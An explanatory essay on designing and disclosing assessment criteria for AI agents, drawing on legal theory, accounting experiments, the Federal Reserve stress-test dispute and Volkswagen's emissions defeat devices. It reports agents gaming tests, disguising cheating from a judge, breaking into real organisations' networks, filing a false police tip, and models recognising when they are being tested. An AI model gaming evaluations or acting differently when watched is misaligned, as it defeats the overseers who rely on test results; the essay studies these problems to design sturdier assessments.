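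The running example is the capital that banks must hold, but the model fits any safeguard that costs a firm money and mainly benefits other people. In one version, the safeguard is worth 0.5 to the public for each firm that adopts it. It costs a low-cost firm 0.1 and a high-cost firm 1. Nobody knows what share of firms have low costs, and every share is equally likely, so the expected share is half and the expected cost per firm is 0.55. This is more than the benefit, so the best rule requires nothing and produces a net gain of zero.

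Under the standard, low-cost firms adopt the safeguard straight away and high-cost firms wait. The regulator sees what share of firms have adopted it and requires it of everyone if that share is above 55 per cent. Firms that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to change course. After those payments, the average net gain is 0.076 per firm.

The advantage shrinks as the regulator becomes less uncertain. When Kotowski and colleagues made middling shares of low-cost firms more likely than extreme ones, the gain fell to 0.046. Once changing course costs more than the safeguard costs a low-cost firm, firms' first actions no longer reveal their costs, and the best rule does at least as well as any standard. This suggests using open criteria for things a developer can easily change later, such as which tools an agent may use, and settling the criteria early for anything that would require retraining the model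 to change.

Large firms create another difficulty. A large firm that knows the regulator is watching may do less than it easily could, expecting the regulator to avoid imposing an expensive correction. A small firm can't influence the outcome this way, but each of the few companies that build the most capable AI models probably could. Their regulator may do better to commit to a rule first, although Kotowski and colleagues find that a regulator can often learn something valuable even from firms that hold back in this way.

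They also assume that regulators enforce rules perfectly and that nobody games them. Gaming is therefore a further disadvantage of rules to weigh alongside the model's recommendation.

### How people respond to precise and open wording

These models assume that people judge their own position accurately. Korobkin doubts that they do, because people tend to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour. In one set of experiments, participants who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured the side they were playing. Most drivers would likewise decide that their usual speed is reasonable. Korobkin concludes that standards will lead to more violations by people who believe they are complying, and to more disputes. Standards should also deter fewer people from harmless conduct than economists usually predict.

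An adjudicator may apply a standard too strictly after an accident, because people who know that something happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. For example, an assessor who knows that an agent broke into a real company's network may think the warning signs were obvious. One precaution is to have somebody judge the transcript up to the decisive action without being told what happened next.

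The most direct experiments on wording come from accounting, where regulators have long argued over whether to replace detailed rules with broader principles. Much of this research concerns leases. One American rule required a company to record a lease on its balance sheet, much like a purchase, if the lease covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's expected life. A manager who wanted to keep the debt off the balance sheet could arrange a lease for 74 per cent. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, notes that the rule could instead have said "most" of the asset's life, which is less clear. Researchers call a report aggressive when it is biased towards the result management wants.

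*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers applied either a more or a less precise standard. With the less precise standard, they were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with each other more. A strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, reduced aggressive reporting under the more precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) says nearly 100 executives took part and suggests fear of litigation as a possible reason for the more cautious reporting.

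Two other studies had similar results. In *Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation*, an experiment with 96 accounting students varied the wording of the standard and whether the students had a motive to report aggressively. Students with a motive reported aggressively more often under the rules-based version. Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, compared real lease reports from 2007 to 2009 by some of the world's largest companies. Some reported under American standards, which had bright lines for leases, and others under international standards, which did not. The findings were consistent with the experiments, though companies under the two systems may also differ in other ways.

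*The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) reports an experiment with professional tax preparers. According to Nelson's review, those who worked under a stricter standard interpreted the evidence more liberally, and their decisions were just as aggressive as those made under a more lenient one. This null result comes from varying how strict the standard was, not how precise, so it does not reverse the finding of Agoglia and colleagues. But it does show that people can make up for a tighter criterion if they have room to choose how they read the facts.

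A numerical criterion can also look like a rule but work like a standard. Nelson describes research in which audit managers disagreed about what "probable" meant, but replacing such words with numerical probabilities did not reliably improve agreement, because people also struggle to estimate probabilities. If a criterion requires an agent to have "less than a 1 per cent chance" of causing serious harm, assessors must still use their judgment to estimate that chance. A numerical limit does work as a rule when it applies to something a program can count.

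Nelson also reports a survey of 253 audit managers and partners, who described 515 client attempts to manipulate reported earnings. When a client had arranged a transaction to fit a precise rule, the auditors usually accepted it, even if the rule came with a warning that it did not always apply. When a precise rule existed but the client had not arranged the transaction to fit it, the auditors were relatively likely to demand a correction. Clients seldom structured transactions around imprecise standards, perhaps because they couldn't be sure it would work.

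However, open wording works only as well as the person applying it. *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1996) found that experienced auditors who had an incentive to approve a client's aggressive method justified it through their interpretation of the accounting standards. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) includes a similar drawback in an economic model, in which principles produce more relevant information than rules but are harder to enforce. A developer's team judging its own agent shortly before launch is in much the same position as those auditors.

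For AI, these results probably apply best to developers, whose compliance managers, like finance directors, can worry about being sued. An agent in a test has no comparable worry, and METR's agents kept gaming their tests when told to stick to methods the designer intended. An open standard may make a developer more careful about what it trains and releases, but the assessor shouldn't expect the same words in a prompt to restrain the agent.

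### Forms between a rule and a standard

An assessor can combine a rule and a standard, most simply by adding a list of factors to the standard. Korobkin's example is a California case, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, about contracts that excuse a service provider from liability for negligence. The court refused to enforce such a clause when it was against public policy, and named six factors that would help to show this. A contract with none of them is easy to judge, but most other cases remain uncertain because the court did not fix the weight of each factor. Diver makes the same complaint about lists in general, and adds that fixing the weights makes a criterion harder to use or less faithful to its purpose. For an AI agent, the factors might include whether an action affected outsiders, whether anyone could undo it and whether the agent asked first.

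A rebuttable presumption is closer to a rule. A specified fact settles the verdict unless somebody proves that it shouldn't. For example, an agent that connects to an unlisted host could fail unless the developer shows that the principal approved the connection. The developer is likely to have that evidence, so it makes sense to ask them for it. This also takes much less time than a full inquiry in every assessment. If applying the rule takes 2 hours, and developers contest one assessment in ten, with each contest taking 20 hours, the average assessment takes 4 hours. But this presumption only helps agents that the rule would fail unfairly. To catch agents that would pass unfairly, the assessor needs to be able to rebut a presumption that listed connections are acceptable.

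A rule with a residual standard settles the common cases by rule and leaves the rest to judgment. Levmore gives an example from American tax law. A shareholder who sells shares back to a company can have the payment taxed as a sale if the shareholder's percentage of the votes falls by more than 20 per cent and ends up below 50 per cent. A shareholder who misses those thresholds can still argue that the payment was "not essentially equivalent to a dividend". This standard helps people who fail the rule. An assessor worried about gaming also needs a standard that works the other way, as anti-avoidance clauses do in tax, so that a run can fail even though it meets the rule.

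### Choosing a form for authorised scope

Diver observes that agencies tend to word prohibitions more precisely than the conditions for a licence. A prohibition usually concerns a single act, while a licence depends on a prediction about complicated future conduct. By the same logic, the criteria for an overall decision to deploy an agent should be more open-ended than a ban on leaving its authorised scope. An assessor could choose the form of the scope criterion in five steps.

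1. **Count the similar cases.** Every run raises the question of which machines the agent contacted, always in the same form, so this part suits a rule. Whether a principal would have approved of what the agent did there depends on the task, which suits a standard.
2. **Check that the deciding fact needs no judgment.** A program can compare network addresses with a list. The list should not rely on names, because a real website can share a fictional target's name.
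3. **Look for gaps that the agent can use on purpose.** Under a host list, these include relaying traffic through a permitted site and doing something harmful at a permitted address. The assessor should test agents on the draft and remove what opportunities it can before adding more wording.
4. **Compare the costs of the two kinds of error.** Wrongly failing an agent for a harmless connection may cost a day's delay. Wrongly passing one that attacks strangers' computers could cost far more, and nobody may be able to undo the damage.
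5. **Choose a form for what is left.** Here the assessor could presume that any unlisted connection fails, and apply the "reasonable principal" standard to actions at listed addresses that affect outsiders, such as sending a message, making a payment or submitting a form.

With this combination, the false tip to the Philadelphia police would pass the host list but fail the standard. An agent that booked a restaurant table at its user's request would pass both. The agents that broke into real organisations would fail the host list. Their developer could try to rebut that by citing the instructions, which described everything as a simulation, but those instructions are not evidence that anybody had approved an attack on a real company.

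The assessor can test the wording before adopting it. Diver suggests giving a sample of readers some hypothetical cases and measuring how often their answers match what the drafter wanted, how often the answers match each other, and how long the readers take. Old transcripts would work well as the cases. If readers agree with each other but not with the drafter, the wording is clear but doesn't serve its purpose, and making it more precise won't help.

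## Deciding what to publish and what to hold back

After choosing the form of a criterion, the assessor must decide which parts of the assessment to show to developers and the public. It can publish any part without the others. For authorised scope, the aim might be that agents act only with their principal's permission. The criterion is the host list together with the "reasonable principal" standard, and the threshold might be at most one failure in 200 runs. The other parts are the test items (the tasks and simulated environments), the grader's instructions and a file of past verdicts.

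| Part of the assessment | Who gains if the assessor publishes it | How somebody could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Developers facing a case nobody foresaw; members of the public who want to dispute the aim | Hardly at all |
| Criterion | Developers checking an agent before the test | Search the wording for gaps |
| Threshold | Developers planning their work; customers comparing products | Stop improving just past the threshold |
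| Test items | Researchers looking for broken tasks or repeating the results | Train on the answers or look them up |
| Grader's instructions | Developers contesting a mark; researchers checking for bias | Train the agent to display whatever the grader rewards |
| Past verdicts | Newcomers who have never been through an assessment | Copy the features of a borderline pass |

The drawbacks of secrecy are easiest to overlook with test items. Outside researchers can't report broken tasks, such as the badly built ones in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, if they have never seen them.

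Secrecy can also favour large developers. Suppose an assessor scores agents from 0 to 100, keeps the pass mark secret and tells developers only whether they passed. A developer that can adjust its agent's score and resubmit the agent can find the mark to within a point in seven attempts by halving the range each time. A small company that can afford only one assessment has to guess the mark.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

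Legal theorists have asked whether officials may work from rules that the public doesn't see. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to treat people who have or haven't obeyed. He imagines a society with "acoustic separation", where each group hears only the rules meant for it.

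One of Dan-Cohen's examples is duress. Courts sometimes excuse people who commit crimes under threat. If everybody knows about the excuse, some people may give in to threats they could have resisted. With acoustic separation, lawmakers could tell the public that threats are no excuse, and tell judges to excuse people who could not reasonably have resisted. The public would have as much reason to resist as if there were no excuse, and judges wouldn't have to punish people who deserve sympathy.

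An assessor could similarly tell developers that an agent fails if it connects to any unlisted host, while instructing graders to overlook a connection caused by a faulty link in the test environment. If the assessor published that exception, developers might put less work into training agents to check where links lead.

The main objection to keeping criteria secret is that a government should not hide the law from the people it binds. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells of a king, Rex, who writes a legal code and announces that he will decide cases by it, but keeps its contents secret. His subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot know. A developer could make the same complaint about a secret criterion, and in many legal systems could also appeal to a right to fair notice.

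The objection is strongest when the secret rule is harsher than the published one. A developer that has followed the published rule has a serious grievance if the assessor fails its agent for something the rule allowed, and a weaker one if the assessor quietly forgives somebody else. Secret leniency can still hurt developers, who may spend months preventing something the assessor would have excused, while a competitor that has hired a former grader knows not to bother. The separation also weakens as verdicts become known, and Dan-Cohen expected real societies to achieve only part of it.

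Hidden test items are easier to defend, because a developer doesn't need to see them to know how its agent should behave. Similarly, learner drivers can prepare for their driving test by studying the rules of the road without knowing the route.

### Announced and unannounced tests

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) analyzes when an authority should announce what it will check. Suppose the police can patrol only a few miles of a long road. If they keep their positions secret, drivers face a small chance of a fine everywhere. If they announce their positions, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. Secrecy works better if the small chance of a fine is enough to make people obey. Otherwise, announcing works better. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools deciding whether to tell pupils what an exam will cover.

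Suppose a developer could fix 100 unsafe behaviours in its agent. The assessor has time to test 10 of them, and each failure costs the developer 50. If the assessor picks the 10 at random and in secret, each behaviour has a 10 per cent chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs the developer 5 on average. The developer will therefore fix everything if each fix costs 4, and nothing if each costs 8. If the assessor announces the 10 behaviours, leaving one of them unfixed costs the full 50, but the developer has no reason to fix the other 90.

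| Cost of each fix | Behaviours fixed under secret testing | Behaviours fixed when the 10 are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor facing the higher cost of 8 has better options than announcing the 10 behaviours it will test. Secret testing would work again if the assessor tested 17 behaviours instead of 10, or if each failure cost the developer more than 80. If the assessor can't change either number, it can announce a longer list and pick its 10 tests from that list at random. With 62 behaviours on the list, each has about a 16 per cent chance of being tested. Leaving one unfixed then costs the developer 8.06 on average, which is just above 8, so the developer will fix all 62. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) use similar reasoning in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* to explain why police concentrate their speed checks in occasional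 crackdowns.

The announced list also protects the assessor against misjudging costs. If the assessor expects a fix to cost 4 but it actually costs 6, fully secret testing achieves nothing, whereas the list of 62 still works. The list should contain the most dangerous behaviours.

The model treats each fix as separate, but fixes to AI agents may not be. Training an agent not to submit false police tips might also make it more careful with other forms, in which case announcing a behaviour would achieve more than the table suggests. But a developer might also train the agent to avoid only the police website in the test. An assessor can reduce that risk by announcing the behaviour ("submitting sensitive forms without permission") and keeping the test websites secret. The assessor also has to draw new tests each time, because if it reuses 10 tests, the developer will learn what they are and fix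 only those.

### Uncertainty about the scoring

An assessor can also publish everything it measures but hide how much each measurement will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. Under a published pay formula, the worker concentrates on the easier one.

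Suppose a developer can spend its budget to prevent either 11 data leaks or 10 destructive actions. If it splits the budget evenly, it prevents 5.5 leaks and 5 destructive actions. If the assessor announces that each prevented incident of either kind earns half a point, the developer scores 5.5 by working only on leaks and 5.25 by splitting its budget, so it ignores destructive actions.

Now suppose the assessor announces that one kind of prevention will have a weight of 80 per cent and the other 20, and that it will toss a coin to decide which is which after the developer has finished. Working only on leaks gives a score of either 8.8 or 2.2. Splitting the budget gives 5.4 or 5.1. The average scores are the same as before, but a developer that dislikes risk may split the budget, accepting a slightly lower average to avoid a possible score of 2.2.

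This works only if the developer dislikes risk, since one that cares only about its average result will still ignore destructive actions. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is more attractive when the worker only weakly prefers one task to the other and when the employer strongly needs both. But opacity also exposes the worker to more risk for the same total effort. A large AI company that can retake a failed test may not mind that risk, but a start-up with one product might.

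Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) try to make publication safer instead. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* describes a field experiment in Kenya, in which more than 1,500 people installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers designed the app to resemble those that lenders use to decide who gets a loan. They first paid people to change particular habits, such as how many texts they sent, to learn how hard each change was. They then paid people according to rules that predicted personal characteristics from phone use, and showed the rules to some participants.

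When people could see an ordinary rule, they changed their behaviour to get more money, which made the rule less accurate. The researchers had also built rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to change, and these performed better than ordinary rules once people knew about them. Such rules generally rely less on signs that are easy to fake.

For example, suppose a safety rubric awards 3 points each time an agent asks for confirmation, and developers find it worthwhile to add a pointless request if it earns more than 1 point. Once the assessor publishes the rubric, pointless requests will multiply. If the assessor cuts the award to 0.9 points, developers have no reason to add them, so the remaining requests are better evidence of caution. But the scores become somewhat less accurate for developers that weren't gaming the rubric. The assessor also has to know how large an award makes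 faking worthwhile, and that could change with each new model.

### The Federal Reserve's stress test

American bank regulators have been arguing about the same choice since 2024. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test that estimates how much capital large banks would have left after a hypothetical recession. Capital is the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the test uses 21 models that combine each bank's data with a recession scenario to project its capital over nine quarters.

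Since 2020 the stress test result has helped to set each bank's capital requirement, through the Fed's stress capital buffer. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent in the test, and it plans to pay dividends worth another 0.5 per cent over four quarters, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. A bank that can make its losses look smaller in the test can therefore hold less capital.

The Fed used to publish the scenario each February, along with a description of the models' structure and main variables, but it withheld much of the detail. In an earlier notice about disclosure, the Fed acknowledged that some people wanted to know more, while others feared that firms would reverse-engineer the test. In December 2024 the Fed announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) that it would seek comment on making the test more transparent. Bank groups sued that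 month anyway. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, was disappointed that it took a lawsuit for the board to act.

#### The proposal and Barr's dissent

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in full. The staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the equations, variables and coefficients, the assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered as the contents to be published. The Fed would also invite comment on the scenario every year, and on any material change to the models before using it. A change would count as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

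Staff expected that banks could plan better, investors could judge banks' risks better, and academics and analysts could suggest improvements to the models. They also expected the public to have more confidence that the test was fair. Bowman made fairness the main point, saying firms should face "clearly articulated and transparent rules", as regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025) reports. The drawbacks given in the memo were that all banks might come to rely on the same models, and that the Fed might be slow to change a model while risks built up in areas it treated leniently.

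Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would game the published models by moving into assets whose risks the models underestimate and by making temporary adjustments to look safer during the test. If many banks bought the same assets, the whole financial system could become more fragile.

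Barr also expected the models to stagnate, because every important update would have to go through a long public review. He expected banks to object only to changes that raised their capital requirements, so the public comments would push requirements down. He also objected that the Fed was publishing the models while still asking whether it should, since it could not take them back if it decided against publication.

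The biggest figure in the dissent, about $115 billion, is the effect of changing the Fed's credit, market and operational risk models, which the Fed could have done without publishing them. Projected capital would have been higher by that amount, or roughly one percentage point, if the Fed had used the proposed models in 2024 or 2025. The proposal relied on changes to the revenue model to offset most of the increase, though Barr doubted that the offset would last. Nobody has estimated how much capital gaming would cost. Barr complained that the Fed's proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not include such an estimate.

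#### The banks' legal argument

In a February 2026 letter, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other business associations argued that the Fed was legally required to publish the test. They reasoned that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they determine binding capital requirements, so the Fed must invite comment on them under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules. The associations also relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, citing a Supreme Court decision that a regulator must make its demands clear enough for firms to follow. The court had paused their lawsuit while the Fed carried out its promised reforms.

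The associations wanted the Fed to take comment on every model change, however small. They have a point, because the threshold for a material change is a bright-line rule, so the Fed could make several changes of 0.19 percentage points without consulting anyone if it counted each one separately. The associations also wanted final models before banks submitted their capital plans, and said the Fed should not use any model it hadn't finalised by then.

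The letter also offers some support for Barr's prediction about one-sided comments. It asks the Fed to give banks more credit for hedges and guarantees and to stop counting certain losses twice, and both changes would tend to reduce projected losses. But it also asks for models that distinguish more finely between types of loan, which could raise or lower a bank's requirement.

#### The freeze and the order of events

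On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) approved the year's stress test scenarios but froze banks' capital buffers until 2027. Bowman said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in its models after hearing from the public. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. He argued that the predicted stagnation had already begun, because the requirements would no longer reflect banks' latest risks.

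Another board member, Governor Cook, warned in a statement that the comment process could give banks both a preview of the test and "a window to change their answers" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The freeze reduced this danger for 2026, because the results would not change any bank's buffer.

Cook's concern depends on whether the Fed publishes the scenario before or after it takes its snapshot of a bank's finances. Under the old timetable, the Fed took the snapshot on 31 December and published the scenario by 15 February, so a bank couldn't rearrange its December accounts to suit the scenario. For the 2026 test, the Fed proposed the scenario in October 2025, more than two months before the usual snapshot date. The October proposal would put the snapshot first again in later years by moving it to 30 September and publishing the draft scenario around 15 October. The banks preferred to keep the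 December snapshot and have the draft in January, which would also put the snapshot first. However, the Fed also proposed detailed guides to how it sets the scenario, and Barr thought these would make gaming easier by restricting the forms a scenario could take.

AI assessors can use the same precaution. A developer would submit a fixed version of its agent before the assessor revealed the test items. The developer could then check the items for mistakes and contest unfair ones, without being able to train that version on them. This doesn't help if the assessor reuses the items for the next version.

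#### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the final rules

In April 2026 a letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), accused the Fed of giving banks the "answer key". It quoted the Fed's own warning, from its defence against the banks' lawsuit, that firms could use full disclosure to improve their results "without materially changing their risk profile".

The letter also cited as a precedent the stress tests that a federal office ran from 2002 on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support much of the American mortgage market. The law required the office to disclose its models and scenarios in full. Both companies passed the tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the government took control of them in September 2008, and they eventually needed a bailout of $187.5 billion.

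This example is sobering, but it is weak evidence about gaming. The letter says the tests were stagnant and used stale assumptions, so they might have missed the danger even if the companies had never seen the models. The example better supports Barr's warning about stagnation.

Campbell (2026) reported in June, in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, that the largest banks' total capital had fallen less than in any test since the 2020 reform. That doesn't mean the banks gamed the test, since the freeze gave them less reason to and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as unusually mild. The models were largely unchanged from the year before, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026).

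The board adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one, with Barr again voting against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will take comments on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging will begin in 2028, according to 鲍's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

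One of the new rules may discourage gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss. A bank that hedges against only one will gain little, though it could still hedge against both if it knew them in time.

Some critics would rather lower the stakes of the stress test. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it instead to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Barr had also proposed separating capital levels from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). An AI assessor could similarly base its verdict on a published test and run a second, unpublished one to look for problems. A bad result in the second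 test would lead to an investigation, not an automatic failure, so developers would have less reason to game it and weaker grounds to complain about its secrecy.

### Publishing the standard and hiding the items

Many AI benchmarks already combine a public description of what they measure with at least some hidden questions. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, does this with AILuminate, which it launched in December 2024 to test whether chatbots give unsafe answers. MLCommons publishes an assessment standard that describes 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and explains what counts as an unacceptable answer. The English version has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden for the official test. MLCommons also keeps the models that grade the official test private.

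The grading scale is public. A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1 per cent of its answers are unacceptable. The lower grades depend on how its rate of unacceptable answers compares with that of a set of reference models. For example, "Very Good" requires a rate less than half theirs. Developers therefore know what to aim for. If a system does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, MLCommons has reason to suspect that the system has learned the practice prompts instead of the standard.

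AILuminate grades single answers, whereas a test item for an agent may be a simulated company with files, staff and a website. Such items are hard to replace once they leak, but benchmark designers can hide some of them. SWE-bench Pro, for instance, has 731 public coding tasks and others that its designers hold back. Hiding tasks helps prevent the kind of cheating that Cursor found on this benchmark, because an agent can't look up an answer that nobody has posted.

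Hidden test items can also show how much public ones inflate scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new set of school arithmetic problems to match GSM8k, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the best models showed little difference. An assessor could adapt this check to safety by writing a private version of each public scenario, with the same hazard but different names, files and websites.

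Hidden test items can leak even if the assessor never posts them. An assessor testing a model that runs on the developer's servers has to send the items there. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, calls one of its question sets "semi-private" for this reason. A developer can also get access by funding a test. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of them, while its competitors had no such access. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, kept some problems back from OpenAI as a check. An assessor should at least publish who has seen the hidden items, since this doesn't help anyone answer them.

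Information about the grader needs similar care. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents which had read a benchmark's paper tried to make their cheating look legitimate to a judge they expected to check it. An assessor can tell developers which conduct fails and how to appeal without describing how the grader detects that conduct. If developers need to see how the grader marks, the assessor can release marked transcripts from retired tasks. Outside researchers could then check the marking for mistakes and bias without seeing the tasks still in use.

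## Guarding against systems that recognise the test

Hiding test items doesn't help if the system can tell a test from ordinary use, because it can then behave well on items it has never seen. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them, and the company sold these cars in the United States for seven model years before regulators found out.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

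American rules limited the cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases, per mile. To check this, a technician puts a car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published driving cycle, which sets the speed for every second. The main American cycle covers 11 miles in about half an hour of driving. Every car follows the same cycle, which makes the results easy to compare. But the cycle is also easy to recognise, because the steering wheel hardly moves and the car's speed follows the published schedule.

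The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that Volkswagen's software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) analysed the engine software and found that it stored curves showing how far a car should have travelled at each point in a standard test cycle. If the car strayed from the curves, the software switched to a setting for normal driving, which weakened the emission controls. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the NOx limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road.

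Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by attaching portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. These findings led the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, to investigate, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but the recall did little to close the gap. In September 2015, after the agencies had demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

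### What each layer of the law contributed

The numerical limit gave the researchers a figure to compare their road measurements with. But Volkswagen would have passed if judged by the limit alone, because the limit applied to the official test cycle and the cars met it there.

The Clean Air Act also bans defeat devices, which are parts that bypass or disable emission controls. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* describes a defeat device as one that "intentionally circumvents" the emission standards, but the law itself is broader. It applies based on the part's principal effect, and it covers anyone who "knows or should know" what the part is for. EPA's regulations also define a defeat device by its effect, as a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, with exceptions such as protecting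 the engine from damage. This ban is a standard that supplements the rule, and it allowed EPA to look beyond the laboratory result.

The third layer was a duty of disclosure. A carmaker applying for approval must list every auxiliary emission control device, meaning anything that senses a condition such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. It must also justify each one that makes the controls less effective. Volkswagen left its software out of its applications, so its certificates did not cover the cars it sold.

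Requiring disclosure helps a regulator because an omission is much easier to prove than a bad purpose. In January 2017, EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary emission control devices in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. EPA could allege that violation while it was still investigating whether any of them was a defeat device.

### Secret tests in America and road tests in Europe

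A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told carmakers that it would add tests for defeat devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports. Its regulations already allowed it to test cars in any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet, and it refused to say which it would choose. This expanded testing led to the case against Fiat Chrysler. But because the official limits apply to the official test cycles, a high reading in a secret test usually leads to an inquiry but doesn't settle it.

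Since September 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass an emissions test on the road, driving for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board. Regulators start from the laboratory limit, which is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre for diesel cars, and multiply it by a tolerance called a conformity factor. The tolerance is needed because traffic and weather vary between drives and the portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory's.

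| New models from | Conformity factor | Permitted NOx on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The first factor allowed for much more than measurement error because it was also meant to give carmakers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the European Commission had in effect relaxed a limit it had no power to change. The European Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022, but only because the cities had no right to bring the case. An assessor who allows a tolerance for noisy measurements should state how much of it covers noise and how much is a concession.

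The European road test is still a published procedure with limits on temperature, altitude and driving style. A carmaker can design a car that is clean within those limits and dirtier outside them.

### Temperature controls and the exception for engine protection

Software can work better under test conditions without recognising the test. In July 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled on Volkswagen cars whose exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces NOx, ran at full strength only between 15 and 33°C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The EU's laboratory test took place between 20 and 30°C, so the system always worked fully there. It worked less well for much of the year in Germany and Austria, where average temperatures are below 15°C. One of the cars had received this temperature control in an update that replaced its original test-recognising software.

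Carmakers relied on an exception in the EU's ban on defeat devices. The exception permits such a device if the need for it "is justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation. They argued that recirculating exhaust in cold weather leaves deposits that wear out engine parts.

The court had already read the exception narrowly in December 2020, when it held that ordinary clogging and ageing did not count and that a carmaker had to show an immediate risk of damage that would create a specific danger while driving. In 2022 it added that the control must be strictly necessary, meaning that no other technical solution was available when the car was approved. A control that met this test still could not qualify if it had to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

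These rulings came more than a decade after the EU adopted the ban in 2007. Until then, carmakers could interpret "justified" in their own favour, as Korobkin would have expected. An assessor who lets an agent exceed its authorised scope when "necessary to complete the task" invites the same argument. The court's last point suggests testing any draft exception on a sample of ordinary runs and rejecting it if it covers most of them.

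### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts, so tests of agents may be especially easy to spot.

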